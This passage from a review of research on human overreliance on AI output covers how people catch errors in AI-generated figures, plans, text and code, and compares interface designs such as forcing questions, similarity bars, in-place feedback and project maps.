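People who had to enter the right figure rejected figures less often, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. The paper's abstract mentions only the missed errors, and presents the requirement as harmful because it reduced engagement and made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Yet people with the requirement judged 68% of the figures correctly, compared with 66% for people without it. That small advantage was statistically significant in the simple comparison but disappeared in a model that also accounted for people's age, attitudes and other characteristics.

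So the requirement changed which mistakes people made without making them less accurate overall. Because there were four wrong figures and three right ones, the overcorrection rate must have fallen by more than the miss rate rose. For example, if the miss rate rose by three percentage points, the overcorrection rate must have fallen by about nine for accuracy to rise by two.

A single table could account for much of that fall. The AI's figure in it was right, but seeing this required specialist knowledge of emissions accounting, and 79% of people got it wrong. Someone who has to supply a better figure and can't find one may reasonably decide that the original was right after all.

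This matters for in-place editing because an editor can make corrections very easy. If Beck and colleagues' result carries over, people will reject more of the model's text, both wrong and right. Whether this is an improvement depends on how common errors are. Suppose 10 out of 100 suggestions are wrong, and easier correction lowers the miss rate by three percentage points and raises overcorrection by nine. People then catch 0.3 more errors and make about eight more needless changes. At 30 minutes per mistake, the travel clerk saves nine minutes by catching more errors, but the needless changes cancel that saving if each takes a little over a minute.

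Correcting an error can also take more work than deleting it. The clerk can remove the closed museum with one keystroke, but has to search for an open one to replace it. A clerk who expects to do that search may prefer not to question the sentence. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people judge the output and another correct it. In InkSync's audit view, auditors similarly only had to mark errors. An editing interface could separate the two steps for one person by letting them flag a sentence now and fix it later, provided it reminds them before they send the email.

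The experiment also supports the distinction between errors people can see and errors they need knowledge to recognise. Participants caught 82% of figures with mistakes such as swapped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the wrong figures that they could recognise only by applying the rules for what counts as a valid figure.

People with a negative view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also overcorrected more. But more than half of the figures were wrong, which favoured people inclined to reject them. Where errors are rare, the same scepticism could make people less accurate.

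Two other changes made no clear difference. People checked the last seven figures equally well whether the first three had all been right or all wrong, so a short run of good output didn't make them careless. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of participants didn't help. A bonus did reduce misses in the maze experiments, but participants there could earn it for every correct answer. Participants here may have thought they had little chance of winning.

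### Making people think before they accept

Some tools add a step that people must complete before continuing. Researchers call these steps cognitive forcing functions. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists serve the same purpose.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* tested two such steps with 214 people. Each person reviewed an AI's plan, and a draft based on it, for each of five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up meeting minutes. In three tasks the researchers had put a fault in the plan (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), which carried over into the draft.

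Participants first rated how ready the plan and draft were. One group then had to choose a step in the plan and identify what the AI had assumed. Another had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback on it.

The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most, and it didn't increase the mental effort people reported. Asking both questions brought no extra benefit and may have done harm. The assumptions question may have worked best because a faulty plan often rests on a faulty assumption, whereas asking what would happen if a step failed mostly takes the plan as given. But participants could choose from a list of possible assumptions, which may have hinted at the fault.

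People nevertheless found the what-if question more helpful. The paper also describes earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people often found the steps that most reduced overreliance frustrating or cumbersome. A company that chose between designs based on user preference could therefore pick the less effective one.

Participants in an experiment have to complete an extra step, but people at work can often avoid it. Many Claude Code users switched off permission requests, and *TreeWriter* participants confirmed changes without looking closely. A question that requires an answer is harder to click through than an "Accept" button, but someone who sees it 50 times a day will probably learn to answer it without thinking.

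The cost-benefit rule suggests that this isn't just laziness. Suppose a question takes 30 seconds and raises the chance of catching an error by 20 percentage points, and a missed error wastes 30 minutes. Asking the question saves an average of *p* × 0.2 × 1,800 seconds, where *p* is the share of outputs that contain an error, so it's worthwhile only if *p* is above about 8%. If the tool makes fewer errors than that, asking every time takes more time than it saves.

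### Stepping in only when needed

A tool could instead prompt users only when they seem to have stopped checking. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. They used a browser extension to record the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people as they solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip with a chatbot whose answers contained planted errors.

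People who let more errors through tended to skip reading the task at the start, return to the chatbot repeatedly and paste in whole sections with little editing. Some hesitated over a wrong answer and asked a follow-up question, but still accepted the answer. People who let fewer errors through usually read the task carefully first and changed text after pasting it.

These participants used a separate chat, so having to copy text across didn't guarantee that they read it. This weakens the idea that copying and pasting protects people from errors, although the study had no in-place group for comparison. The behaviour may also depend more on the person than on the interface, since someone who knows little about a subject will probably both rely on the chatbot and miss its errors.

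Liu and colleagues identified the signs but didn't test a tool that acts on them. An in-place editor couldn't use pasting as a signal, but it could detect when someone accepts a paragraph faster than they could have read it. This signal would sometimes be wrong, because a user may quickly accept a sentence they recognise as exactly what they had in mind.

### Showing writers how much they have borrowed

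*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) describes an editor that shows the model's influence without blocking anything. Writers paste the AI text they have consulted into a side panel. As they write, bars show how closely their draft resembles that text in features such as wording and structure.

In a first experiment, 47 people wrote about a short story, with an AI suggestion for one of two tasks. Seeing a suggestion made people's writing more like it, though the difference in wording was small. The share of distinct words in common rose from 9.3% to 10.8%. The effect was stronger when people saw a complete answer than when they saw an outline. But the complete answers all came with an analytical task and the outlines with a creative one, so the task could explain the difference.

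Four students then tried the editor. One saw a bar jump after pasting in some text, and another worked to bring the bars down. A third concluded from the panel that they could rely on the AI more. The study shows that such a display can make people notice what they borrow. It doesn't show that they check it, because the study had no planted errors and didn't measure whether the writing was correct.

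Similarity could even mislead people about what to check. If the clerk rewords the sentence about the museum, the similarity bar falls, but the sentence may still wrongly imply that the closed museum is open.

### Correcting the model's answer directly

In-place editing may have a clearer advantage once someone has found an error. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025), presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, compared two ways of correcting a model. In the usual method, the user describes the mistake in a new message and the model rewrites the whole answer. With in-place feedback, the user edits the mistake inside the answer and deletes whatever depended on it, and the model continues from there.

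Most of the tests used software in place of a human user. One model, which had access to the right answer, identified the error and suggested a fix, and another made the edit. On a set of hard science questions, a small version of Google's Gemma model first answered 5.6% correctly. After repeated feedback, it reached 27.0% with ordinary messages and 53.2% with in-place edits.

Ordinary messages often failed because the model repeated the mistake or fixed it and then made another later in its reasoning. The researchers also tried sending the edited answer back as a new message while keeping the old conversation in context. That version reached 51.6%, so for this model most of the gain seems to have come from correcting the exact passage.

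Fifteen people who had written research papers used both in-place feedback and ordinary messages to improve summaries of papers they knew. They were more satisfied with in-place feedback and found it much less tiring, but they most liked being able to switch between the two. With ordinary messages, they had to reread a new draft every time, and the model sometimes changed passages they hadn't mentioned or undid earlier corrections. In-place edits left less to recheck, although the sentences after an edit could still change slightly.

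This is good evidence that in-place editing makes repairs more reliable, but weak evidence about whether it helps people find errors, because the automated tests began with feedback that located the mistake. In-place editing lowers *r*, the effort of a repair in the cost-benefit rule, which should make checking somewhat more worthwhile. But the clerk still has to know that the museum has closed before they can replace its name and let the model rewrite the directions that follow. If they change something that was right, the model may write several more sentences based on that mistake.

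The method also needs a model that can continue from edited text, a feature that most commercial providers don't currently offer, according to Choi and colleagues.

### Maps of what a coding agent has changed

Coding agents pose a different problem because one request can change many files. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), a design study with the toolmaker JetBrains, points out that the reviewer is often a co-author who knows the project well. That knowledge could help them notice a change that doesn't belong, but it may fade if the agent does most of the work.

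Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe-GUIDE*, tried to preserve it with a project map that shows the main parts of a program and how they work together, and highlights the parts the agent has just changed. Sixteen developers used a coding agent to make three successive additions to a project, half with the map and a chat panel and half with the chat panel alone.

Afterwards, both groups understood the features they had built about equally well, with median scores of 6.0 out of 16 with the map and 5.5 without it. Developers with the map did better on how the parts were related, while those without it did better on where the code was. Developers without the map took about four and a half minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, while those with it kept roughly the same pace. With eight people in each group, these differences are tentative.

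The experiment can't show whether the map helped people catch errors, because the researchers planted none and everyone's code passed the tests. The developers' behavior suggests that the map did more to help them notice changes than to make them check those changes. The agent's work updated the map 19 times, and after nine of those updates the developer looked at an affected part before making another request. Developers used tests and displays of the changed lines to check whether the code was right.

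Developers with the map also trusted the agent slightly less. But all eight said they had accepted at least some changes without really checking them.
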